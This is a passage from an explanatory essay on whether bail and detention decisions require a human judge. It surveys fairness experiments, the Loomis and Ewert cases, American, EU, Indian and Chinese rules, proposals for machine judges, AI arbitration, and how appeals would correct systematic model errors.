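It also applies after a system is adopted. A legislature might knowingly adopt an automated system and find, twenty years later, that no one in the courts had decided a bail case without it. Voters could still legally abolish the system, but they would have little idea of the consequences and few people able to decide cases in its place.

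### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines four possible grounds for one and finds that none justifies it: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the complaint that machines do not treat people as individuals, and harmful side effects on others. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he thinks the answer to flawed automation is better machines, unless there is reason to believe that machine errors are harder to fix than human ones.

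Instead, Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the simplest sense, a risk tool is well calibrated if about 34% of the people it gives a 34% chance of rearrest are rearrested. Huq's right is broader, and is also meant to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* explains that this is a claim to be assessed with a sound tool, more than a claim to a correct decision.

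Human review can also add errors, according to Psyche. If a machine graded students and most of the complaints came from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, fallible reviewers might wrongly raise many of those grades. Something similar could happen at bail hearings if most requests for a human judge came from defendants with private lawyers.

Huq's argument is persuasive for government decisions in general, since few people need a human to calculate their tax bill. It is less persuasive in Daniel's case, because he may be one of the two in three people with his score who would not be arrested again. If the county jailed him on a well-calibrated score, he would have received everything he is owed under Huq's right and could still be in jail for no good reason. A human judge might make the same mistake, but Daniel could at least try to persuade her that he is not like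 the others. Huq accepts that people may be better than machines at some decisions, and rejecting a general right to a human decision leaves room for a narrower one in detention cases.

### What people think is fair

Lord Sumption also predicts that people will accept losing a case more readily from a human than from a machine. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested something close to this in two experiments. In the first, in 2020, 1,710 Americans each read a story about a man called John Smith who was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied at random in three ways:

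- a human or an algorithm made the decision;
- John did or did not get a hearing (before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words);
- the reasoning was easy to trace, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply.

The stories described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, algorithms scored 0.47 points lower than humans.

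The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants, and the gap was 0.58 points. The regression results imply these average ratings:

| Bail procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Hearing | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning hard to trace | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning easy to trace | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

A hearing and traceable reasoning each made the algorithm seem fairer, but they did at least as much for the judge, so they did not narrow the gap between a judge and an algorithm that followed the same procedure. The two scored about equally only when the algorithm offered both and the judge offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting". This matters for bail because many defendants now get so little from a human judge, though a court could also restore the judge's advantage by improving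 its human hearings.

They estimate that 29% of the gap came from a belief that the algorithm was less accurate and 27% from a belief that it was less thorough. Doubts that it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts that he felt able to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. If these estimates are right, better evidence of accuracy would do more to make the public accept algorithms than the kind of dignity Waldron describes. But the estimates depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Participants also rated fairness before accuracy, so some may have rated the algorithm less accurate because they already thought it unfair.

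Giving reasons specific to the case may do more to make automated decisions seem fair than making their reasoning traceable. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about university admissions, daycare places and an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister. Individual reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between them, though none of the decisions involved custody.

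The newest experiments add a third procedure, an algorithm with a human in the loop. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested it with 7,651 participants and stories about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding human review eliminated the fairness gap overall but only narrowed it among Black liberals. The review was thorough in some stories and brief in others, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar notice in the Dutch law journal NJB, and even a brief review was enough to eliminate the overall gap.

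### Feeling fairly treated

A judge who glances at a recommendation may seem about as fair as one who checks the record behind it, but only the judge who checks is likely to catch a mistake. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad algorithm acceptable to the public. Their results support Green's similar worry about human oversight.

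A defendant can also feel fairly treated when he was not. If a friendly magistrate lets Daniel speak and thanks him, but had already made up her mind, he may go to jail satisfied with the hearing even though, by Waldron's standard, she has wronged him. Conversely, someone may distrust a careful and accurate procedure because a machine carried it out.

Courts have practical reasons to care about these feelings, because people who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept the ruling and obey the law. Lord Sumption's prediction is reasonable in that respect, though the experiments measured opinions about fairness, not compliance. The participants were also reading about a stranger. A person who will lose his job unless he is released by Monday may care much more about his chance of release than about who decides.

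### What is different about detention

The public does not clearly object more to machines when liberty is at stake. In the first experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, participants rated the algorithm lower than a human judge by about 0.35 points for a refund decision, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but the differences between these three gaps could easily be due to chance.

Waldron's argument covers any serious loss, so it applies to losing a home or professional licence as well as to losing freedom. Danaher's covers all public power. But detention makes the lack of consent more obvious, because a defendant cannot choose another court the way a shopper can avoid a retailer that uses a machine arbitrator. The arguments from role-reversibility and mercy are strongest for prison, because only a living being can lose years of its life. They are stronger at sentencing and parole,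 where officials consider blame and second chances, than at bail, where the legal decision depends mostly on risk.

Detention is also irreversible, because a court cannot give back a month in custody the way it can refund a fine with interest. This is a reason to take great care, but not in itself a reason to use a human judge. If a machine made fewer mistakes, irreversibility would be a reason to use the machine.

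The most defensible claim is a narrow one, that before the state holds Daniel for more than a short time, a person with the power to release him should listen to him and decide that he belongs in jail. Neither a hurried bail hearing nor a signature on a machine's draft satisfies that claim. If judge and machine were equally accurate, honouring it would take only the judge's time. If the machine were clearly more accurate, honouring it would also mean jailing some people whom the machine would have released, and they would have a moral claim of their own.

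## What does the law allow today?

Few laws directly state a right to a human judge. Most instead limit how much of a decision an official may hand to a machine. American courts generally let a judge use a risk score as one factor among several. European law restricts fully automated decisions, and a draft in India would bar risk scores from the courts altogether.

### Loomis and the secret formula

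Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS is the leading American case on risk scores at sentencing. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three of the tool's scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

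Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the judge had sentenced him as a member of a group instead of as an individual, and that the formula included his sex as a factor. All seven justices of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected these arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

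Loomis's objection to secrecy relied on a 1977 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices replied that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge. He had also seen a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answers. But checking the answers would not reveal a flaw in the formula. Daniel could object if his missed court date were recorded in error, but if a secret formula gave that date five times the weight it deserved, neither he nor the judge would know.

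The justices accepted that a sentence based mainly on group data might violate due process, but found that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS took a defendant's sex into account. The justices held that including sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that his judge relied on it. They did not rule on whether the formula violated equal protection, a separate constitutional guarantee, because he had not argued that it did.

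The court then restricted how Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with COMPAS scores must list these limits and carry five warnings:

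- the vendor has refused to disclose how the formula weighs the facts;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular checks as populations change;
- its makers developed it for the prison authorities, not for sentencing.

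These limits are hard to reconcile with the uses the court approved. A judge may use a low score to divert an offender from prison, but that is itself a decision about whether to imprison. The court probably meant that a judge may use a score to keep someone out of prison but not to send someone there. If so, an offender with a high score still loses a chance of diversion that one with a low score gets.

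The limits are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge cited the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. After the challenge, he said he would have passed the same sentence without them, and the justices accepted this, though almost any judge could say the same. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell which of these a judge had done.

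Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they used it. She also disclosed that the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, yet refused to let its maker file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the tool's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing.

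The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. It applies only to sentencing because Loomis did not challenge other uses of COMPAS.

### Who has to show that a tool works

Wisconsin's Supreme Court required a warning about the lack of a local validation study, while Canada's Supreme Court held that a similar failure to validate broke the law.

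Jeffrey Ewert was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder and had spent over 30 years in Canadian federal prisons. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and developers had tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Prison officials had used some of the results in deciding his security level, whether to let him out on escorted visits and whether to recommend parole.

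The expert whose evidence the trial judge accepted thought the tools were probably less reliable for Indigenous prisoners, but could not say whether the difference was tolerable or severe. Nobody knew, because the prison service had done no research on the concern, though it had been aware of it since 2000.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven judges to two, that the prison service had broken the law by not checking whether its risk scores were valid for Indigenous prisoners. A statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate, and the majority held that this information includes risk scores. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required the service to record a prisoner's score correctly, but not to check whether the test behind it worked.

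Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners, or that they were so unreliable for them as to be arbitrary. These claims required evidence that only the prison service could collect, whereas under the statute it was enough that the service had not checked whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. That makes the statute much more useful to a prisoner, though Parliament could amend it and it binds only the prison service. The court also only declared that the service had broken the law. It did not order Ewert's release or forbid the tools.

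### American statutes

Some American states go further than Wisconsin and require officials to consider risk scores. The opinion in *Loomis* lists several examples from 2016, including Kentucky, where sentencing judges must consider the results of a risk assessment, and Washington, where they must consider a risk report if one is available. New Jersey requires a risk assessment before most bail decisions. A judge there who releases someone on terms that differ from the tool's recommendation must explain why, so it is easier to agree with the tool.

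Other states have limited secrecy or delegation. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection. It also lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores and bars toolmakers from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for evidence. Loomis would have won his main point under such a rule.

A 2025 Virginia law requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and forbids any such decision without a human decision-maker's involvement. Judges may still receive a machine's recommendation, and defendants may object to it in the usual ways. The law does not define how much involvement is enough, so a judge who approves a recommendation after ten seconds may well comply.

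Federal rules mostly settle who decides whether to detain someone. The federal bail statute gives that power to a "judicial officer", and in interim guidance of July 2025 the judiciary cautions judges against delegating core functions to AI. When the police arrest someone without a warrant, the Constitution requires at least that a neutral magistrate promptly confirm there is probable cause to hold them (*Gerstein v. Pugh*, 1975). The magistrate need not be a lawyer. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Supreme Court let court clerks issue some arrest warrants because they were neutral, detached and capable of judging probable cause. The justices were plainly thinking of people, so a county would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that a good enough machine also qualifies.

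### Europe's limits on fully automated decisions

Two European Union laws on personal data restrict decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR generally covers immigration detention, but not criminal cases handled by police, prosecutors and criminal courts.

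A companion law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers those. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention from the authority responsible. Article 11 alone would not stop a member state from passing a statute that lets software order Daniel's detention, provided he could ask for a human to step in. The directive does not require that person to be a judge.

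A decision that a human signs may still count as "solely" automated, although the word seems to exclude it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score that officials almost always follow. It probably wouldn't apply to Dane County's judges, who overrode about a quarter of recommendations. It might apply to ICE's officers, who almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, if they worked in Europe. No clear threshold separates the two situations, and the case was about lending, so courts may read the directive differently.

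The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence. It is unclear how far this ban applies to bail scores, and a fixed table of points like the PSA may not count as AI under the Act.

The EU AI Act permits AI in courts but classes a system as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are exempt from this class. The maker of a high-risk system must test it, document it, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The court must assign competent staff to oversee it. The Act's preamble says that a human must make the final decision, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not create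 a duty by itself.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules for the class that includes courts will now apply from December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Some other parts of the Act start later still, and it is expected to take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026).

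| EU rule | What it restricts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions outside criminal justice | In application since May 2018 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decisions in criminal justice | Member states had to adopt it by May 2018 |
| AI Act, ban on some crime prediction | Predicting offences solely from profiling or personality | In application since February 2025 |
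| AI Act, high-risk rules for courts | Untested or poorly supervised AI that helps judges decide | Not until December 2, 2027 |

A European court that starts using a language model to draft bail rulings this month must therefore comply with data protection law, but the AI Act's testing and oversight rules will not apply for another year. Enforcement is weaker than it appears in the table. Data protection regulators have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a defendant would normally have to raise the issue on appeal.

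### India's proposed ban

India's Supreme Court went further on June 3, 2026, when it published draft rules for all Indian courts and tribunals. The *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) create a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly, but regulation 20 prohibits certain uses, and no authority may relax those prohibitions. One reads "no AI System shall be used for Risk Scoring for any purpose", and its examples include flight risk, reoffending and eligibility for bail. Another forbids using AI to predict an accused person's future behaviour.

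Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* contrasts the Indian draft with the EU's approach, which allows and regulates many such tools. Under the Indian draft, Daniel's judge could not look at a PSA score produced by an AI system, even as one factor among twenty.

In sentencing, by contrast, Regulation 20 allows an AI system to help if there is a human in the loop and the judge treats its output as "advisory only" and evaluates the question independently. Regulation 8 makes the official who uses AI solely accountable for the decision, so a judge who passes an unlawful sentence could not blame the model's opacity or its invented facts.

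At first sight, the law seems to draw the line in the wrong place. A bad bail score might keep Daniel in jail for a few extra weeks, while bad sentencing advice could add years to his prison term. If a judge's review is enough to protect him from bad sentencing advice, it is hard to see why it is not enough for a bail score.

The best defence of the draft is that it distinguishes between kinds of reasoning rather than levels of harm. Because it bans predictions about the accused everywhere, an AI system advising on a sentence could consider only the law and the past, such as the range the statute allows, the facts the court has found and the sentences in similar cases. A judge can check these against the record but cannot check a forecast about one person. Defendants at the bail stage are also still presumed innocent, which makes it worse to jail them for something they might do.

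This makes the line coherent in principle, but it would be hard to maintain in practice. Past sentences already reflect judges' predictions about who is dangerous, so a language model that learned from them might recommend a longer term for a young man with no job without ever mentioning risk. The draft tries to prevent this by banning "unexplainable" AI wherever liberty is at stake. It defines an explainable system as one that can give an understandable account of its reasoning, the factors it used and their weights. If courts accept the model's own written reasons as that account, the ban will not stop hidden predictions. If they require an accurate account, all language models may fail the test, and the permission to use them in sentencing would have little effect. The ban could also exclude a formula like the PSA, even though Daniel could check every point of it.

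Under the ban, judges would still have to predict whether Daniel will come back to court, and they would do it by intuition. Utah's judges released more people on their own recognizance when they had the PSA, and Indian courts would give up any such benefit. The draft also might not cover tools like the PSA, because it defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" outputs from data, and lawyers could argue over whether a fixed table of points learns.

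Regulation 8 requires officials to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but lets them skip this if they record their reasons in writing. In sentencing, this loophole conflicts with regulation 20, which requires a "human in the loop", because the draft defines that term to include verification. Regulation 20 should prevail because it is stricter and allows no exceptions, but the drafters could remove the doubt with one sentence.

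Someone harmed by a prohibited use could apply for a remedy to the court where it happened. But if the regulations conflict with another law, the other law prevails, so India's Parliament could still authorise risk scores by statute.

The rules don't take effect until a chief justice gives formal notice of a starting date, separately for the Supreme Court and for each High Court and the courts below it. The official notice invited comments until June 20, 2026, though Supreme Court Observer gives a later deadline of July 15. Neither Supreme Court Observer nor coverage of a late-November speech on the subject reports that any court has adopted the rules, so they are best treated as a proposal.

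That speech came from D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India. According to Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, he set out five tests on November 28 for any AI tool in a courtroom:

1. Humans keep control of judicial decisions.
2. No AI probability scores play a part in matters of personal liberty.
3. Litigants know whenever a court uses AI in their case.
4. The technology reaches people without digital access.
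5. Secure systems and sovereign databases protect sensitive court data.

He said that a tool that fails any of the five tests does not belong in the courtroom. The tests have no legal force, since he has retired. The second matches the draft's ban on risk scoring. The third is broader than the draft, which requires courts to inform the parties only when a tool "materially assists" in ways that may affect their case. Treating all five as equally essential seems too strict. A transcription tool that did not help people without internet access would fail the fourth test, although it would do them no obvious harm.

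### China's rule for its own courts

A December 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from replacing judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI results only for reference, remain responsible for their rulings, and may stop using an AI tool at any time. As written, the opinion forbids autonomous judging more clearly than EU law does.

The opinion directs the lower courts, but it is neither a statute nor one of the court's formal judicial interpretations, which have binding legal force. So a defendant could not expect to overturn a sentence just by showing that the judge had ignored the opinion.

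The same opinion encourages courts to use AI to recommend similar cases and to warn when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, reports that AI tools in Chinese courts monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges an incentive to conform to the tools' output. Judges keep the formal power to disagree, but may have to justify their disagreement to a superior. The rule against replacing judges does not address this pressure, which could lead judges to usually follow the tool even though a human signs every order.

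### A human right to a human judge

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, wrote that report for the UN General Assembly. She takes the strongest position of any official discussed here. In her view, a tribunal is independent and impartial only if it gives people "access to a human judge". She also recommends that states never use predictive analytics as a basis for detention. That recommendation would rule out using the PSA as a ground for jailing Daniel, though perhaps not as a guide to how often he should report after release.

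A special rapporteur is an independent expert whose reports do not bind states, though the treaty she interprets does. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a fair hearing before a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal". The UN committee that monitors the treaty has called this right absolute. Her reading could gain force if that committee or national courts adopted it. In the United States it would have little direct effect even then, because the Senate approved the covenant on the understanding that people could not enforce it in American courts without further legislation.

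Article 14 does not mention humans, but the omission proves little either way, because the drafters finished it in 1966 and had no reason to mention them. Satterthwaite offers little legal argument connecting the treaty to her conclusion and relies largely on what judges told her. Some said that guilt is so serious a matter that only a human verdict respects the defendant's dignity. Others said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. The second argument has weakened, because in some experiments language models now write reasons that apply the law at least as consistently as judges do.

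Her argument from independence is stronger. She warns that governments and companies can influence rulings by shaping a system's design, and that judges may know too little about a vendor's product to notice. A tribunal whose software the prosecuting government can alter is not independent in any ordinary sense. But this argument supports giving the judiciary control of the system, and would not rule out a machine that only the judiciary could change.

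Article 9 of the same treaty offers better support in Daniel's case. It requires the authorities to bring anyone they detain on a criminal charge promptly before "a judge or other officer authorized by law to exercise judicial power". The UN committee reads this as a right to appear in person. The European Convention on Human Rights has a very similar clause. The word "officer" suggests a human being more strongly than "tribunal" does, and the purpose of the rule is to let someone outside the police see the prisoner and hear any complaint of ill-treatment. A court could still decide that a machine serves that purpose, but the government would have to explain how.

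Satterthwaite does not think a human signature on a system's output is enough. She writes that judges often cannot verify what a system has done, and that checking it fully would use up the time the system was supposed to save. Even so, a right of "access" to a human judge need not mean that a human decides first. She notes that some states use or are considering automated decisions under a judge's supervision for high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints, and she urges caution about automation even in small claims. Her report does not settle whether a detained person would have enough access if a machine ruled first and a judge was available the next day.

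## Could a machine decide first and human judges hear the appeal?

If a machine ruled on Daniel's bail tonight and a judge could hear his appeal tomorrow, the judge would be doing roughly what appeal courts already do for trial judges. Trial judges work under supervision and nobody expects them to be right every time, so supporters of autonomous judging can ask why a machine should not take their place at the bottom of the hierarchy. The answer depends on how courts would test the machine and whether a person in jail could get its mistakes corrected in time.

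### Judging a judge by results

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, makes the best-known case for machine judges. He argues that courts should evaluate a machine by its rulings and ignore how it produces them. He proposes a Modified John Henry Test, in which a program and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing whose they are. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because most defendants don't get them.

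The panel would grade opinions by whether they persuade. Volokh reasons that software that can write a winning brief for either side could write both and adopt the more persuasive one. He asks how panel members who agree with the result could still say that the machine is bad at judging.

Courts would hand over decisions in stages, with the machine first drafting opinions for a judge to review. If judges almost never had to change the drafts, the court would let it decide cases itself, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. Volokh calls this a switch from "retail" evaluation, which checks each piece of work, to "wholesale" evaluation, which checks the system once. He expects machine judges to give fuller reasons than human judges, who often rule in a single line, and to be free of some human prejudices, such as favouring a lawyer who gave money to the judge's campaign. He also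 thinks American constitutions were written on the assumption that judges are human, so most courts could not make the change without an amendment.

Persuasion is a sensible test for questions of law, but Daniel's hearing is mostly about whether his explanation is true and whether he will come back to court. Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs a different test, and suggests using cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later. That could test how well a machine judges Daniel's story about the notice sent to his old address, but it could not fully test predictions about whether defendants will return, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A panel of retired judges might also approve of mistakes that judges commonly make. Volokh replies that the people who select human judges are prone to overlook the same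 mistakes.

The comparison with a law firm has another weakness. A new partner is still the same person a year later, but a developer may replace a language model several times in that period. The court would have to repeat the wholesale evaluation for every version.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that a valid ruling has to rest on reasons of the right kind, and that even a machine that perfectly predicted how a good judge would rule would get its answer from correlations between patterns in legal texts. Volokh answers this type of objection with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal follows programmed legal rules, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. Volokh would choose Robby if its opinions persuaded the panel more often than Hal's.

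They disagree about what a court owes the person it jails. If it owes Daniel a correct result and a justification he can contest, Robby may be good enough. If it owes him the actual grounds on which someone decided to jail him, Robby has no such grounds to give. However, the grounds a human judge states are not always the actual ones either.

### Rules that suit the machine

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, are more concerned with how machine judges would change the law. They contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which emphasizes standardization. They expect machines, which are cheap and look impartial, to push courts towards codified justice, and they expect that shift to make machines still more attractive.

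Some murder laws, for example, require courts to decide whether the killer had a "malignant heart". If a machine assessed the measurable facts of a killing well but judged this poorly, legislators might redefine murder to leave it out. Bail law could change in a similar way. Daniel's release now depends on whether any conditions would reasonably assure his return, but under a revised statute it might depend only on his score.

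Re and Solow-Niederman also fear that the legal system would become harder to understand and more alienating. They warn that dividing the work between humans and machines creates its own problems, and put more hope in governments shaping the market for these systems. Having a machine decide first and a judge hear appeals would be one such division. The judge would see only the cases where someone asked for an exception, and might come to see exceptions as a nuisance.

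In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) welcomes standardization and imagines a country founded in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. It can also advise people beforehand on whether a planned action is legal. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who believe judges should follow the words of a statute, have to accept such a system. The argument is stronger for a tax rule than for bail. A textualist can conclude very little about Daniel from the words "reasonably assure", so somebody still has to exercise judgment or program it into the system.

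### Are there any robot judges?

Volokh expected machine judges to appear first in arbitration, where both sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched what Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) calls the first AI arbitrator from a major arbitral institution. It handles two-party construction disputes in which the parties submit only documents, so it does not have to judge whether live witnesses are credible. The association trained it on past construction awards, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The parties check its summaries of their arguments, it drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises and issues the award. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*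 states that "no case is decided solely by AI".

By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, so it had provided almost no evidence about how a similar system would work in courts. The association estimates that the arbitrator will cut costs by 35 to 45%, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

Arbitration is also a poor model for a system that relies on appeals. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that American courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, and generally cannot examine the reasoning. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side accused a human arbitrator of letting ChatGPT decide the dispute. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction,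 without ruling on the accusation. A Canadian court, however, set aside an award for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors, such as invented cases.

The claims about Estonia are older and weaker. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the country's Ministry of Justice had asked its chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story, adding that a human judge would be able to revise the decisions. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the *Wired* article misleading and says that the public sector had no such project "or even an ambition". The ministry did plan to automate orders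 for payment, a simple debt-collection procedure that accounts for about half of Estonia's civil cases. In April 2026, Mystal's *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* still said that Estonia uses AI judges for small claims, although the Estonian law firm Ellex says in *Robot judge* that none are in use.

Mystal also repeats larger claims about China, where the government says AI adjudicates millions of cases a year. AI-judged cases in Beijing reportedly take 40 days on average, with hearings of 37 minutes, and litigants accept 98% of the rulings without appealing. Ellex describes the Chinese systems as generating judgments under human oversight, and China's highest court has told lower courts that AI may not replace judges, so these figures do not show that a machine decided anything alone. The 98% acceptance rate also does not show that the rulings are right. If one ruling in ten were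 wrong and litigants appealed only 2% of rulings, at least eight in ten wrong rulings would stand.

The newest project is in Abu Dhabi, whose justice department plans an AI platform for its courts. *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* (Erin, 2026) reports that officials promise to keep it under human control. None of these systems lets a machine jail people on its own authority, so the case for human appeal as a safeguard has to rest on reasoning about how such appeals would work.

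### The same mistake, thousands of times

Suppose a state holds 100,000 bail hearings a year, and one ruling in ten wrongly jails somebody. Each of those 10,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning an appeal in time, because most have no lawyer or leave jail within days. If hundreds of judges make these mistakes separately, appeals will correct about ten of them and leave the other 9,990 uncorrected.

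Now suppose that one model makes all the rulings and is wrong equally often, but that its mistakes come from four faults. Whenever one person wins an appeal, the court corrects the same fault for everyone. If a fault affects *n* people, the chance that at least one of them wins is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Invented fault | People wrongly jailed | Chance that at least one wins |
|---|---|---|
| Treats every missed court date as deliberate | 6,000 | 99.8% |
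| Ignores relatives' offers of help | 3,000 | 95% |
| Mixes up people with similar names | 900 | 59% |
| Misreads one county's abbreviations | 100 | 10% |

On average, appeals would correct about 9,400 of the 10,000 mistakes, compared with ten under the human judges. Judges would have to be far more accurate than the model to make up that difference.

The calculation makes the machine look better than it should, however, because it treats appeals as independent. Appeals against the same fault are likely to succeed or fail together. If the reviewing judges think it reasonable to treat every missed date as deliberate, all 6,000 people will lose, and so will the next year's 6,000. A fault that doesn't show in the written reasons might never come up on appeal. Human judges would also make mistakes, but their mistakes would vary, so a defendant whom one judge would wrongly jail might go free before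 another.

An appeal can also correct a fault too late to help people already in jail. If the winning appeal takes four months, most people jailed in the first month will already have left jail, and mainly later defendants will benefit. The court would need the power to find and reopen every affected case without waiting for each person to file. American courts have little of that power in immigration detention.

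The contrast with human judges is smaller for questions of law, because when an appeal court rules that a statute does not allow cash bail for a certain charge, every trial judge below it must follow that ruling. The contrast is much larger for questions of fact and judgment. A ruling that one judge misunderstood Daniel's mother does not help defendants whose mothers were misunderstood by other judges. If one model decided all of their cases, such a ruling could expose a fault in the model.

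Mistakes by the appeal court would spread in the same way. If it wrongly concluded that the model was too lenient towards people with pending charges, the resulting change to the model could put thousands of people in jail.

### What a useful appeal requires

An appeal needs a record, and a machine could easily keep a better one than many bail courts do. It could store every document, every word of the hearing and the exact version of the model used. A lawyer could then rerun the case under conditions close to the original.

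The appeal also needs reasons that a lawyer can attack. Mystal objects that companies keep their systems' reasoning secret, so nobody can expose it or argue against it on appeal. A court could refuse to buy a system whose reasoning is secret. Written reasons can be incomplete, so Daniel's lawyer should also be able to rerun Daniel's file with changed details and show the reviewing judge any difference in the ruling.

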